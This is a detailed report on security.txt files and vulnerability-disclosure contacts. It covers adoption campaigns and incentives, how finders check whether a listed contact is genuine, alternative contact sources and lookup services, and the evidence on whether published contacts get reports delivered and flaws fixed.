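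| Addition to the email | Universities that adopted within 100 days |
|---|---|
| None | 5 (6%) |
| Short instructions | 8 (10%) |
| The name of a nearby university that already had the file | 4 (5%) |
| Both | 4 (5%) |
| No email (control group) | 0 |

The emails worked, but only on a small share of recipients. All 21 adopters were in groups that had been sent an email, and the chance of that would have been less than 1% if the emails had made no difference. The differences between the four versions are too small to show which wording was best. Naming a neighbour produced no visible benefit. That idea came from staff at a university computing centre, who said they usually looked at what nearby universities were doing.

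Most universities never replied to Eckstein and colleagues, who had emailed the general address in each university's legal notice and introduced themselves as students. Many of the emails may not have reached anyone responsible for security, or may not have seemed important. They suggest that a sender the universities know, such as the BSI or the security team of the German research network, might do better, but nobody has tested this yet.

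On 11 November 2023, the researchers sent a second email to all the universities, including the control group, revealing that they had been running a study. Sixteen universities adopted the file within a week, compared with only three in the previous three months. Eckstein and colleagues don't explain the jump. The email may have served as a reminder, or universities may have reacted to learning that somebody was checking. Because the control group received the same email, there was no comparison that could show which. The jump is still a good reason for anyone planning a campaign to write more than once and to tell recipients that a later check will follow.

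By the end of March 2024, 59 universities (14%) had a file. Two universities that had published one after the first email had already removed it.

### Files that a platform adds

A platform can increase the number of sites with a security.txt file far more quickly than an email campaign can. A campaign of 322 emails persuaded 21 universities to publish one, whereas a single decision by the shop platform Shoptet gave files to so many Czech shops that it skewed a survey's language figures. A high Czech figure therefore reflects one supplier's decision and is weak evidence of how Czech businesses regard vulnerability reports.

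Such a file usually directs the finder to the platform, which causes the same difficulty as the contacts that sites inherit from Moodle. The platform can repair a fault in its own code for every shop at once. But if the owner has linked the shop to an unprotected spreadsheet of orders, only the owner can fix it, so the platform has to forward the report. This is easy because the platform has the owner's account details, but no study has measured how often platforms do it.

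From 2021 through 2023, the Digital Trust Center's sources supplied 157,000 reports, mostly as lists of IP addresses, and it often had to send its warnings to the network's owner. In SIDN's *SIDN introduces incentive to encourage use of security.txt*, Van der Veen says that network owners don't always pass these warnings on, sometimes because they fear for their reputation. Van der Veen also hopes that hosting companies will publish security.txt for their customers and name themselves as the contact. That can work only if hosting companies treat forwarding warnings as part of their service.

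A platform could list its own address first and let each shop owner add a second one. The format has no label for whose address each Contact line gives, so the platform would need to explain this in a comment or in the linked policy. The owner's address would also be more likely to go out of date than the platform's.

The Dutch have so far relied on making the file easier to create. SIDN, which runs the .nl domain, and the Dutch association of domain registrars have promoted a WordPress plug-in and support for security.txt in the control panels that customers use to manage their hosting. SIDN's *Getting from an IP address to a cybersecurity officer* reports that DirectAdmin and Plesk, two widely used panels, had added support by October 2024. The share of .nl domains with a file was then 2.66%, compared with 2.2% in January. This is an early result, because the plug-in had been out for only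 a few months. But an option in a control panel still depends on the customer noticing it and having an address to enter, whereas Shoptet's customers didn't have to do anything.

SIDN also planned to pay registrars, the companies that sell .nl domains, a rebate for each domain whose website had a valid and usable security.txt file. It expected to start in the first half of 2025. The rebate was meant to be temporary, lasting until enough sites had the file for adoption to continue without it. SIDN can check every .nl domain automatically, which makes the scheme cheap to run. There is no published measurement of its effect. A registrar could earn the rebate by placing one identical file on thousands of customers' sites, so the scheme's effect would depend heavily on what SIDN accepts as "usable".

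### Why ads.txt spread faster

The rebate resembles the pressure to publish ads.txt, another plain text file at a fixed address on a website. IAB Tech Lab, a standards body for online advertising, introduced it in 2017, the year of Foudil's first draft. Fraudsters were claiming to sell advertising space on well-known news sites, and buyers in automated auctions had no simple way to check. A website uses ads.txt to list the companies that may sell its space. The buyer's software reads the file and can refuse an offer from anyone who isn't on the list.

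Large buyers soon applied this check. Google's buying tool stopped purchasing ad space through sellers not listed in the site's file, and some buyers avoided sites that had no file. A publisher could therefore lose sales by ignoring the format, and if it forgot to list a legitimate seller, it would discover the mistake within days from the missing income.

When an organisation has no security.txt, the extra work falls on the finder, who has to search for another contact and may give up without the organisation ever learning that somebody tried. An error in the file is just as hard for the organisation to notice. If a shop's Contact line has a typing mistake, its mailbox stays empty, as it would if nobody had found a flaw.

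The organisations that read security.txt most systematically can't supply the missing pressure to publish it. The Digital Trust Center and CISA use the file when they find one, but otherwise look for another contact, because their purpose is to get the warning through. Refusing to warn a company that has no file would defeat that purpose, whereas an advertising buyer can walk away from a sale and lose very little.

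Customers are in a better position to insist. A government department can require a valid file in its tenders and check for it before signing, at almost no cost, and large companies could ask the same of their suppliers. The Dutch tenders show that even a government with its own rule rarely does so. If such checks became common, they would need to include a test message to the listed address, because a customer who only confirms that security.txt exists gives the supplier no reason to read the mail. Advertising buyers, by contrast, use the contents of ads.txt in every transaction.

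## Finding a contact and checking that it is genuine

One or two websites in a hundred have a security.txt file, and on those a finder can get a contact in seconds. Deciding whether to trust the contact takes longer, because anyone who takes over a website can rewrite the file and receive the reports. For all other sites, and for flaws in software that has no website of its own, the finder has to look elsewhere for a contact.

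### Reading the file

The finder should start with the exact host that has the flaw. A file on the parent domain is only a lead unless its policy mentions that host. One command fetches the file, here for shop.example.com:

```
curl -i --proto '=https' --max-filesize 32768 https://shop.example.com/.well-known/security.txt
```

This command checks the site's certificate, allows only HTTPS and prints the server's headers above the file. curl doesn't follow redirects by default, so the finder can see where a redirect leads before following it. If the well-known path has no file, the finder can try the old location, /security.txt. *Finding Vendor Contacts*, a checklist from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, gives both locations but misspells the first as /.well_known/, with an underscore. A finder who copies that address will probably conclude that the site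 has no file.

The size limit in the command comes from RFC 9116, in which Foudil and Shafranovich suggest that parsers may refuse any file that is larger than 32 KB, has more than 1,000 lines or contains a field longer than 2,048 characters. They suggest this because a hostile site could serve a huge or malformed file to crash or exploit the program reading it. Their signed sample has about two dozen lines, so the limits should exclude very few genuine files. The limits matter most for programs that visit thousands of unknown sites.

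The finder checks that the file's Expires date is in the future and that any Canonical lines include the address requested. The linked policy is worth reading before any further testing, and it may show whether the organisation accepts reports about the affected product.

An attacker can set up a redirect, so the finder should check where it leads. A redirect from shop.example.com to example.com is easy to accept. If a redirect leads to an unfamiliar domain, the finder should look elsewhere for evidence that the organisation owns that domain. The same caution applies to links inside the file, including those to the report form and the encryption key.

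Some sites serve the file only over plain HTTP or with an invalid certificate. Somebody on the network could have changed such a file in transit, so the finder needs to confirm the contact even if everything else looks right.

### What a hijacked file looks like

An attacker who controls the web server at example.com can replace the address in the Contact line with their own and leave the rest of the file unchanged. The file still comes from the right host, with a valid certificate and an expiry date that has not passed, but messages to the contact address go to the attacker without the organisation knowing.

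The harm depends on what the report describes. If it describes a flaw in the hijacked website, the attacker may learn little because they already control the site, although the owner loses a warning. But a security.txt file can also cover products. If an attacker controls only the website of a company that makes smart doorbells, a report about a flaw in the doorbells' software could give them access to thousands of homes. Finders should therefore check the contact most carefully when a flaw affects more than the site that serves the file.

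RFC 9116 recommends the Canonical field and an OpenPGP signature as protection. OpenPGP is a widely used system for signing and encrypting messages: the publisher signs the text with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has changed it since. Each check proves less than it may seem to:

| Check that succeeds | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
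| HTTPS certificate | The file came unaltered from the server for that domain | Who controls the server |
| Canonical lists the file's address | The text names this address as one of its homes | Who wrote the text |
| Signature matches the key linked in the file | The holder of that key signed this exact text | Whose key it is |
| Signature matches a key confirmed elsewhere | The organisation's key holder approved these contacts | Whether the file is the latest version and anyone reads the mailbox |

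The Canonical field alone does not stop an attacker, who can write any address in it. It is better at catching files copied by accident, such as the Moodle file on Oxford's site. Mismatches between the field and the file's actual address are common, so a mismatch is probably a mistake far more often than an attack, but it is still a reason to confirm the contact.

A signed file also needs the Canonical field because, without it, an attacker could copy a genuine signed file from one of a company's hosts to another, and the signature would still match. With a signed Canonical line, the finder can see that the company meant the file for a different address.

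An attacker can still get around a signature in several ways. They can delete it, and the file will still be valid. They can restore an older signed file that lists a mailbox they have since acquired, which will work until the file's Expires date passes. They can also sign a new file with their own key and link to that key in the Encryption field.

That last option is why the finder needs a second source for the key. Foudil and Shafranovich leave the job of verifying it to the finder, and warn against assuming that the key in the Encryption field is the one that signed the file. In practice, many publishers do use the same key for both. Poteat and Li found signed files on 185 domains, 2.5% of those with a file, and tried to check each signature automatically with the key from the Encryption field:

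| Result | Domains |
|---|---|
| Signature verified | 125 |
| No standard key file at the link | 30 |
| Signature failed, or the key or signature was malformed | About 20 |
| No Encryption field | 10 |

So a program could verify about two thirds of the signed files. But the test took each key from the file it was checking, so a hijacked file with the attacker's key and signature would also have passed. The 125 successes are evidence only that these publishers had set up their keys properly.

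A good second source is one that an attacker who has broken into the web server can't edit, which rules out other pages on the same website. It could be a copy of the key saved during an earlier report, or a security advisory that the organisation signed last year. The finder could also phone the organisation and ask someone to read out the key's fingerprint, a short code that identifies it.

Because few files are signed, most finders will have to check the contact itself. They can compare the file with an archived copy from several months ago, which an attacker who compromised the site last week could not have changed. If the contact is a bug bounty platform, they can search for the organisation there instead of following the link.

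The amount of checking should match the risk. For a minor fault on an ordinary site, a current file with an address at the organisation's own domain is enough. A flaw that would expose many people justifies spending half an hour checking the contact against a second source.

### Contacts outside security.txt

Several other sources can supply a contact or help to confirm one:

| Source | What it covers | Can a program read it? |
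|---|---|---|
| SECURITY.md | One code repository | Partly, because it is free text |
| Security Insights file | One software project | Yes |
| CSAF provider metadata | A supplier's security advisories | Yes |
| DNS Security TXT records | A whole domain | Yes |
| Abuse contacts in WHOIS or RDAP | A domain name, IP address or network | Yes with RDAP, less reliably with WHOIS |
| National response team | Organisations in one country | Programs can use lists of teams, but a person handles the case |

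SECURITY.md is the main security contact file for open-source software. GitHub recommends that it explain how to report a vulnerability and which versions still receive fixes. The file can be in the repository's top-level directory or in certain subfolders. A program can easily detect it, but may not be able to tell which email address is for vulnerability reports if the file lists several.

Ayala and Garcia (2023), in *An Empirical Study on Workflows and Security Policies in Popular GitHub Repositories*, looked for security policies in about 173,000 popular repositories in December 2022. Kancharoendee, Phichitphanphong and colleagues (2025), in *On Categorizing Open Source Software Security Vulnerability Reporting Mechanisms on GitHub*, studied Python projects that already had at least one published security advisory. *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline*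 (2026) compares projects that publish advisories through their own GitHub repositories with others named in GitHub's advisory database. The results vary widely:

| Study | Repositories | Share with a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ayala and Garcia | About 173,000 popular repositories | 7% |
| Ayala and Garcia | The 4,894 with the most stars | 19% |
| Kancharoendee and colleagues | 679 Python projects with a past advisory | 45% |
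| *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* | Projects that publish their own advisories on GitHub | 69.3% |
| *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* | Other projects in the advisory database | 39.5% |

These figures come from different samples, so they don't show growth over time. They do suggest that a project with a known history of vulnerabilities is much more likely to have a policy. A first report may prompt maintainers to write one, or a policy may help reports become published advisories, but the figures don't show which. A finder will probably find no policy for an obscure library. *An Empirical Study of Security-Policy Related Issues in Open Source Projects* (2025) cites the 7% figure from earlier work rather than measuring it again.

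Kancharoendee and colleagues read 302 security policies and found that 94% offered a private channel. Email alone was the most common choice, at 41%, and 13% relied only on GitHub's private advisory form. Nine policies listed no channel.

The same study counted 787 security-related issues that people had posted publicly, in 58 repositories, after the project set up a private channel. This probably overstates the number of leaked vulnerabilities, because the count relies on labels such as "security" and "risk", and the study's own example is a feature request. More than half the issues came from people already connected with the project, who may have had good reason to discuss them publicly.

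If a project has no private channel, CERT/CC's *find vendor contact* suggests opening a public issue to ask how the maintainers would like to receive vulnerability reports. The issue should leave out the details of the flaw. This kind of first message is also sensible for any doubtful contact, although a reply doesn't prove who sent it.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF)'s *Security Insights Specification* describes a more structured file, security-insights.yml, in which maintainers record their project's security practices, including how to report vulnerabilities. Each copy describes the version of the software it comes with, so a finder should read the newest copy in the repository, not one from an old release. The tools that read the file mostly assess how well projects manage security. There seems to be no published count of projects that have it.

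The CSAF field in security.txt links to a provider metadata file, which mainly helps programs find advisories that a supplier has already published. The file is less useful to someone who has found a new flaw, but it may include contact details for the team responsible for the advisories, which gives the finder another address to compare.

Fewer than 0.02% of the domains searched in July 2026 had DNS Security TXT records. Domains with these records include gov.uk and fortinet.com, which belongs to a security equipment maker. The records are a good second source where they exist, because someone who breaks into a web server doesn't automatically control the domain's DNS. According to *DNS Security TXT, Five Years On*, the proposal now ranks an authenticated source above an unauthenticated one when the two differ. DNSSEC, a system of digital signatures for DNS, provides the authentication.

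WHOIS covers far more of the internet. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?*, reviewed 15 large reporting efforts. One of them, a 2016 campaign, used WHOIS to notify the operators of 80% to nearly 100% of the affected machines, depending on the flaw. But WHOIS contacts can be wrong. Nearly all the efforts that relied on email had trouble with incorrect abuse or generic contacts, and some reports reached strangers. Poteat and Li add that European privacy law has removed much of the useful contact information from WHOIS. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos cite evidence that RDAP, the newer protocol, still lagged behind in coverage.

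An abuse contact best suits a known flaw on somebody's server, where the network operator can pass on a warning. For a new flaw in a product, the finder needs to contact the maker. If none of the sources gives a contact, the best guess is security@ at the organisation's domain, since it accounted for 46% of the email addresses in Poteat and Li's distinct security.txt files.

A national response team or CERT/CC can help when the owner can't be reached or a new flaw affects several suppliers. The people who found a 2017 weakness in Wi-Fi encryption first contacted at least six suppliers, and CERT/CC eventually brought in 84. National teams have been less effective in large notification campaigns because there were more affected organisations than they could reach. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for known vulnerabilities, is an alternative for these campaigns.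 It sends reports to network owners who have signed up and proved that an address or domain is theirs.

### Services that search all of these

A lookup service queries many of these sources at once. The disclose.io project launched a free one in 2026. Its launch post, *Introducing lookup.disclose.io*, lists 22 data sources and 16 kinds of input, including domains, software packages and hardware models. Given a package name, the tool can find the package's repository, then the organisation behind it, then that organisation's security.txt.

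According to the tool's documentation, *lookup.disclose.io*, a current security.txt file or DNS record on the exact domain ranks first. Contacts for the owner rank above those for a hosting company or other related party, and national teams rank last. If the tool reaches a security.txt file only by following links from another asset, it doesn't treat the file as authoritative. The documentation calls all results "routing leads, not proof of ownership".

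*Feedback Requested*, a disclose.io post, describes errors in the chain of links that the project found in its own tests of the tool. One maintainer of webpack, a popular tool for building websites, had an email address at qq.com, so the lookup led to Tencent, which runs the email service. For the Python package cryptography, the project's page was on GitHub, so the lookup led to GitHub and its owner, Microsoft. For hardware, the lookup tool made up addresses from the device's registration number and presented them as verified.

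The project tested the tool in public at two security conferences in Las Vegas in August 2026. Users there reported more errors, which *What Vegas Told Us About lookup.disclose.io, and What We Changed* (2026) lists:

- An organisation's page on GitHub led to Microsoft.
- A customer's server on a software company's platform led to the software company.
- PowerDNS, which makes DNS software, appeared with a bug bounty platform it had left long before, although its security.txt file had the right contact.
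- google.com, hackerone.com and bugcrowd.com appeared to have no security.txt, because of a fault in the way the tool checked certificates.

disclose.io fixed these within days. A current security.txt file now overrides older entries in outside catalogues, which is right for PowerDNS but has a cost. If an attacker rewrites a file, the old catalogue entry may be the only sign that something has changed, and the tool may now hide it. A finder who wants a second source should look at the catalogue or platform directly.

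*Feedback Requested* also says that the tool cannot invent a contact because it contains no language model, whereas a chatbot may produce a convincing but fictional address. The hardware error shows that ordinary code can also produce one. The tool still returns guessed addresses such as security@, but it labels them unverified and ranks them below published ones.

These posts describe individual errors, so they don't show how often the tool is right. A similar service, *Find Security Contacts for Any Software*, searches more than 30 sources, shows where each result came from, and advertises verified contacts for most sites. Because so few websites have a security.txt file, most of those contacts would have to come from elsewhere, so finders should check the stated source before relying on one.

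### A worked case

Suppose a finder notices that a ferry company's booking site, tickets.example.com, shows other passengers' passport numbers to anyone who changes a digit in the page address.

1. Ask the affected host. The finder tries both locations on tickets.example.com and finds no file.
2. Try the organisation's main site. example.com has a file with a current date, and the linked policy covers the booking site.
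3. Check the file for anything odd. The certificate and the Canonical line are fine, but the file has no signature and the only contact is a mailbox at example.net, a domain the finder has never seen.
4. Compare it with a source the web server doesn't control. An archived copy from the spring gives security@example.com. The company has no DNS Security TXT records, and a lookup service repeats the contact in the current file.
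5. Resolve the disagreement before sending any details. The finder calls the number printed on an old ferry ticket, asks for the IT department and reads out both addresses. If the company had hired an outside firm at example.net to handle reports, the staff could say so. They have never heard of it, and confirm that security@example.com still works.
6. Send the report to the confirmed address, and tell the staff on the phone that somebody has changed their security.txt file. If nobody had answered, the finder could have taken both problems to the national response team.

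## Whether a published contact gets reports delivered

No study appears to have tested whether a report sent to the contact in security.txt is more likely to arrive, or to get a flaw fixed, than the same report sent somewhere else. The evidence is indirect and consists of counts of the addresses in the files, one survey in which addresses collected by hand did much better than guessed ones, and several campaigns that mixed their contact sources or didn't use security.txt.

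Delivery takes five steps: the site has a file, the file lists a usable contact, the message arrives, a person reads it, and the organisation fixes the flaw. The process can fail at any step, but good figures exist only for the first two.

### How many sites an automated email can reach

Findlay and Abdou recorded what kind of contact each file listed in their December 2021 crawl, so their figures cover both of those steps:

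| What the domain had | Domains | Share of the top million |
|---|---|---|
| A valid file | 4,864 | 0.49% |
| A file with at least one email address | 4,100 | 0.41% |
| An email address other than the security@example.com placeholder | 4,044 | 0.40% |

The last row assumes that the 56 files with the placeholder listed no other email address. A program that can only send email cannot reach about a sixth of the domains with a file. Far fewer are out of reach for a person, because 1,440 files listed a web page or form and 35 listed a telephone number. The totals overlap, so at least 640 files must have offered more than one kind of contact.

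Language appears to be a minor obstacle. Only 21 of the files listed preferred languages without including English, and nearly half listed no preferred language.

The 4,044 domains do not represent 4,044 security teams, since large companies and shop platforms list one contact for many sites.

More sites have a file now. URIports counted 12,510 domains with one in 2025. If the share with a usable email address is still 83%, an automated email could reach about 10,400 of them, or just over 1% of the million domains. That estimate is probably too high, because URIports also counted faulty files.

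So few sites have a security.txt file that it can do little for a notification campaign. Suppose a campaign has 10,000 ordinary sites to warn. About 125 have a file, and about 104 of those list an email address. Suppose also that guessed addresses bounce at 46% of sites, as they did in the German survey described next, and that listed addresses never bounce. Using the file would then get the message to about 48 more sites, or half a percent of the total. For a finder reporting one flaw to a site that does have a file, however, only the last three steps are still in doubt.

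### Guessed and collected addresses in the German survey

The best evidence on arrival comes from the questionnaires that German DAX companies received in 2023. *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* describes how Neef and colleagues looked for a security team's address at each company and fell back on security@ plus the company's domain if they found none. They wrote to 36 companies this way:

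| Source of the address | Companies | Known bounces | Completed questionnaires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected by hand | 10 | Not reported | 4 |
| Guessed (security@) | 26 | 12 (46%) | 0 |

The only other company to complete the 2023 questionnaire did so by post. The difference between the groups is unlikely to be luck. If the four answers had come from the 36 companies at random, all four would have come from the group of ten less than 1% of the time. Bounced emails don't fully explain the difference either, because 14 guessed addresses accepted the message and none led to a completed questionnaire.

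Neef and colleagues had already sent two emails to general company addresses, which produced no completed questionnaires. The four companies answered only after a third message went to their security teams. The repeated contact may have helped, but the second email had made no difference.

None of this isolates the effect of security.txt, because a company that publishes a security contact usually also has staff to read the mail, which other companies may lack. If those 26 companies had put a security@ address in a file without appointing anyone to read the mail sent there, their results would probably have been much the same.

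It is also unclear how many of the ten addresses came from security.txt. Neef and colleagues checked the file first, then searched the website and Google. In their section on future work, they refer to the successful contacts as addresses from security.txt, but their description of the method doesn't support that for all ten. Only ten of the 40 companies had a file at the time, and some files contained no email address.

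The message was also a survey, which a security team might ignore even if it acts quickly on vulnerability reports. Neef and colleagues sent their 2025 survey to press offices partly because they found, while planning it, that many security teams accepted only vulnerability reports at their published address. The four answers out of ten may therefore understate how well these addresses work for reporting vulnerabilities.

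The finding of 12 bounces is easier to apply to vulnerability reports, because any message sent to a nonexistent address bounces, whatever its content. Almost half of these guessed addresses at some of Germany's largest companies failed, so a finder who guesses an address should watch for a bounce and have another address ready.

### A campaign that used security.txt

*Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) describes the campaign that comes closest to a real test of whether a published contact gets reports delivered. The researchers searched about ten million websites for exposed API keys, the credentials a program uses to log in to another company's service. They found 1,748 that still worked, including keys belonging to a major international bank, and set out to warn 2,435 website owners and outside suppliers.

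Emails went to the address in each recipient's security.txt, if there was one, and to security@, abuse@, webmaster@ and info@ at the recipient's domain. Of 9,746 emails, 5,658 (58%) bounced. For 1,668 recipients (68.5%), at least one email got through.

The 2025 campaign checked every site for security.txt, but its results don't separate listed addresses from guessed ones. The totals suggest that the file contributed very little. Four guessed addresses for each of the 2,435 recipients would make 9,740 emails, and the campaign sent 9,746. Some files may have listed security@, which the campaign was using anyway, and some recipients may not have received all four guesses. Even so, the campaign relied almost entirely on guessed addresses, so security.txt can hardly have affected the overall bounce rate.

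Bounces from guessed addresses evidently cluster, probably because some domains don't receive email at all or reject messages from unknown senders. Nothing got through to 31.5% of recipients, but if each address had a 58% chance of bouncing regardless of the others, all four would have bounced at only about 11%. After three bounces, a fourth guess is therefore less likely than usual to get through, and the time is better spent finding a published contact.

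Demir and colleagues searched by hand for contact addresses at 68 of the most critical organisations they had failed to reach, in finance, health, government and law, and found one for 61 of them. Most of these organisations therefore had a contact, but not one that a program could guess.

Evidence from another text file, ads.txt, gives a better idea of what published addresses can achieve. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024) reports on about 1,900 notifications to website publishers, advertising networks and advertisers. The publishers' addresses came from ads.txt and the networks' addresses came from sellers.json, a related file in which networks list the companies whose advertising space they sell. Recipients opened 79.5% of the messages, a higher rate than in earlier notification research.

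The study suggests that the rate was high because of where the addresses came from, but it did not test this by sending some of the messages to other addresses. Even if the explanation is right, security.txt may not achieve as high a rate, because companies have less reason to keep it current.

### Published contacts that did not work

Publishing a contact doesn't guarantee that anyone can use it. In *Your Vulnerability Disclosure Is Important To Us* (2023), van Hove, van der Ham-de Vos and van Rijswijk-Deij reported a real flaw to public bodies in the Netherlands and Belgium. The flaw let outsiders send email that appeared to come from the organisation and passed the usual checks. They looked for a security contact on each organisation's website and used the general address if there was none.

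Several of the contacts they found were dead ends:

- One municipality's reporting page linked to a form that no longer existed.
- Another required a login with DigiD, the Dutch government's digital identity system, which shut out anyone abroad.
- A third gave a ciso@ address, for its chief information security officer, that rejected mail from outside the organisation.
- On some pages, the address on display differed from the one in the link underneath it.

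In other cases the message seemed to go through, but a follow-up call revealed that nobody had received it. More than half of the organisations that promised a reply by a certain time missed the deadline, sometimes because the people at the listed address didn't know they were the contact.

These contacts came from ordinary web pages, and few can have come from security.txt, since only 8% of Dutch municipalities had a valid file in January 2023. But any of these faults could also affect an address or page listed in a Contact line. A validator would accept both the ciso@ address and the DigiD page. Van Hove and colleagues recommend that an outsider test the whole procedure, which would have exposed the ciso@ problem at once, whereas a test message from inside the organisation would have arrived normally.

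Intermediaries were not a reliable alternative. The Dutch national response team confirmed the email flaw but said it wasn't a security problem and took no further action. The response team for municipalities promised to warn its members but had not written to any of them three and a half months later. Van Hove and colleagues then contacted the organisations directly, which worked much better. Even an imperfect published contact is valuable here because it lets the finder bypass a coordinator who disagrees about the flaw or is too busy to pass it on.

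### What the WHOIS comparison shows

Only Findlay and Abdou have directly compared security.txt with another source of contact addresses. For every domain with a valid file, they looked up the abuse contact in WHOIS. They retrieved 2,477 contacts, and none matched the contact in the domain's file.

Findlay and Abdou conclude that the result raises further doubts about WHOIS as a source of contacts for vulnerability reports, but it is weak evidence for that. A domain's abuse contact usually belongs to the company that registered or hosts the domain, so the two addresses would differ even if both worked perfectly. The comparison shows that a finder who uses WHOIS will reach someone other than the person the site's owner chose. Findlay and Abdou didn't send any reports, so they couldn't test which recipient is more likely to read one or fix the flaw.

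The file still helped where the lookup found no abuse contact. If each of the 2,477 contacts belongs to a different domain, that was nearly half of the domains that had a security.txt file, though some of those lookups may have failed.

Findlay and Abdou greatly understate WHOIS's advantage in coverage over security.txt across the web as a whole. They compare the 0.49% of domains with a valid security.txt file to a 3.8% rate for WHOIS, which they get by dividing the 12,000 abuse contacts in a 2016 campaign by its 310,000 affected machines. But a single contact can cover thousands of machines on one network, so the campaign reached the operators of most of the affected machines.

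The drawback of abuse contacts is that they reach the network's operator, who often can't fix the flaw. In *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale*, Brüggemann, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) reported 5,806 exposed medical systems through only 550 abuse addresses, asking hosting companies and other large providers to forward the warning. Four weeks later, the number of exposed systems had fallen by between 2% and 15%, depending on the type.

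Brüggemann and colleagues judge that their warning campaign had little effect, but their count of systems is a poor measure of repairs. About 3,000 medical imaging systems had disappeared and about 2,850 new ones had appeared, many of them probably the same machines with new network addresses. The study also had no control group of systems whose operators received no warning. Of the 26 people who answered the questionnaire, 13 said the system was a honeypot, a decoy meant to attract attackers.

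*Behind the Curtain* (2025), a study of how hosting companies respond to notifications, calls security.txt the most straightforward way to notify whoever is actually responsible, though not necessarily the most effective. A small shop may not understand a report sent to its security.txt contact, while its hosting company could fix the problem in minutes. The study also proposes a shared database of contacts for researchers. If notification campaigns recorded bounces there, along with the source of each address, they would provide part of the missing comparison between security.txt contacts and other addresses without a special study.

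### Replies and repairs

Once a message has arrived, finders usually judge success by whether somebody replies. The recent campaigns drew on different sources of addresses and had very different results:

| Campaign | Source of the addresses | Personal replies | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demir and colleagues | Mostly guessed, some from security.txt | 70 from 1,727 sites (4%) | Exposed keys down 50% in 14 days |
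| *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* | ads.txt and sellers.json for most | 68 from about 1,500 recipients (4.5%) | |
| Brüggemann and colleagues | Network abuse contacts | 26 questionnaires from 550 addresses (5%) | Exposed systems down 2–15% in four weeks |
| van Hove and colleagues, Dutch municipalities | Security or general contacts on websites | 16 of 37 (43%) in the first round | About a third of 88 in 90 days, in the second round |
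| Danish and colleagues | Any contact on the website | 18 of 150 (12%) | 7 of 150 (5%) |

The last row comes from *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026), in which Danish, Acharya and colleagues reported private links in text messages that let anyone with the link see a customer's personal details. Of the 177 services affected, only five had a security policy section on their website, and two of those had a page for reporting bugs. Another 27 services had no usable contact. Most of the other reports went to customer service. The researchers spent 15 minutes on the phone explaining the flaw to a representative and then a manager at a large sporting goods retailer, but the call produced no result.

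The three campaigns with thousands of recipients or affected systems each got personal replies from about 4% or 5% of the people they wrote to, although one guessed its addresses, one took them from security.txt files and one used abuse contacts. The two smaller efforts did better. Danish and colleagues attached a video or other evidence of each flaw, and van Hove and colleagues wrote to municipalities in Dutch about a standard they were obliged to follow. A careful individual report may matter more than the source of the address, but that is only a guess based on five campaigns that each dealt with a different flaw.

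A reply is also a poor sign of whether the flaw was fixed. In *Keys on Doormats*, an energy company and a supplier to a country's main banks both cancelled their exposed keys without answering. So did the operators of two public-sector systems, one of which held threat assessments of schoolchildren. Van Hove and colleagues found no strong link between replying and fixing. Some municipalities thanked them but left the flaw in place, and others fixed it without replying. A finder who hears nothing should therefore check whether the flaw is still there before trying another contact.

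How successful a warning campaign appears depends on what counts as a repair and when it is measured. In the campaign about exposed keys, website owners removed half of the keys from their pages within two weeks, compared with about 10% a month before the warnings. But they had cancelled only 26% of the working keys, and anyone who has already copied a key can still use it after it is removed from the page. After about six months, the number of keys still visible had risen again, from 706 to 1,019, while the number still working had fallen further.

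Half of the 88 Dutch municipalities in the second round had a disclosure policy. Just under 40% of those (roughly 17) fixed the flaw within 90 days, compared with just under 30% of the others (roughly 13). That modest gap could easily be chance. As with the DAX result, the policy itself may not explain the gap, because a municipality with a policy probably takes security more seriously in other ways.

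Comparing the repair rate of a large campaign based on security.txt with those of earlier campaigns wouldn't settle whether a published contact gets reports delivered. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos list four earlier campaigns that all took their email addresses from WHOIS, with repair rates of 2.25%, up to 18%, up to 20% and 57%. The campaign with the highest rate followed Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that had been in the news for weeks. Because rates varied this much with the same source of addresses, a different rate in a security.txt campaign couldn't be attributed to the change of source.

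### A trial that would settle it

The comparison has to use the same message about the same flaw, sent to an address chosen at random. None of the campaigns above did this. Random assignment is needed to compare replies and repairs, because if a sender writes to both addresses, nobody can tell which message prompted a repair. Bounce rates can be compared without it, since a sender can write to both addresses and see which message comes back. Demir and colleagues could publish that bounce comparison from their existing records, although only a few sites would have a listed address.

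A suitable site would have the flaw, a current security.txt file and an email contact other than security@ at its own domain. The last condition is needed because there is nothing to compare when the guessed and listed addresses are the same, but it excludes many sites, since security@ made up 46% of the distinct email addresses in Poteat and Li's data. The researchers would randomly send the report to either the listed address or security@, so both groups would consist of organisations that had published a contact. This would remove the main problem with the German survey, where the two groups contained different kinds of companies.

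They would count bounces after two days, personal replies after two weeks and repairs after 30 days, using an automatic scan to check for repairs. The number of sites depends on the outcome. These estimates use the usual standard of an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level:

| Outcome | Assumed rate, guessed address | Assumed rate, listed contact | Sites needed in total |
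|---|---|---|---|
| Bounce | 46% | 10% | About 50 |
| Repair within 30 days | 30% | 40% | About 710 |
| Personal reply | 4% | 8% | About 1,100 |

The rates for guessed addresses roughly follow the studies above, but those for listed contacts are assumptions. If the difference in repair rates were five percentage points instead of ten, detecting it would take roughly four times as many sites.

Finding 710 sites would be the hard part. Domains that share a contact have to count as one organisation, or a single team's response could decide the result. Earlier surveys found about 30% to 50% as many distinct files as domains. At that ratio, the 12,510 domains counted in 2025 would represent roughly 3,700 to 6,300 organisations. About 84% would list an email address, and a little over half of those addresses would differ from security@. So the top million sites would include perhaps 1,700 to 2,800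 suitable organisations, and between a quarter and two fifths of them would need to have the flaw to reach 710.

Serious flaws are rarely that common. Demir and colleagues found working keys on fewer than one site in a thousand, which would give the trial two or three organisations. Van Hove's email flaw, which affected about a third of Dutch municipalities, is closer to being common enough. The trial could instead combine many flaws over several years and assign the addresses at random within each flaw. An organisation that sends warnings all year, such as the Dutch government's Digital Trust Center, is better placed to do this than a university group with one scan.

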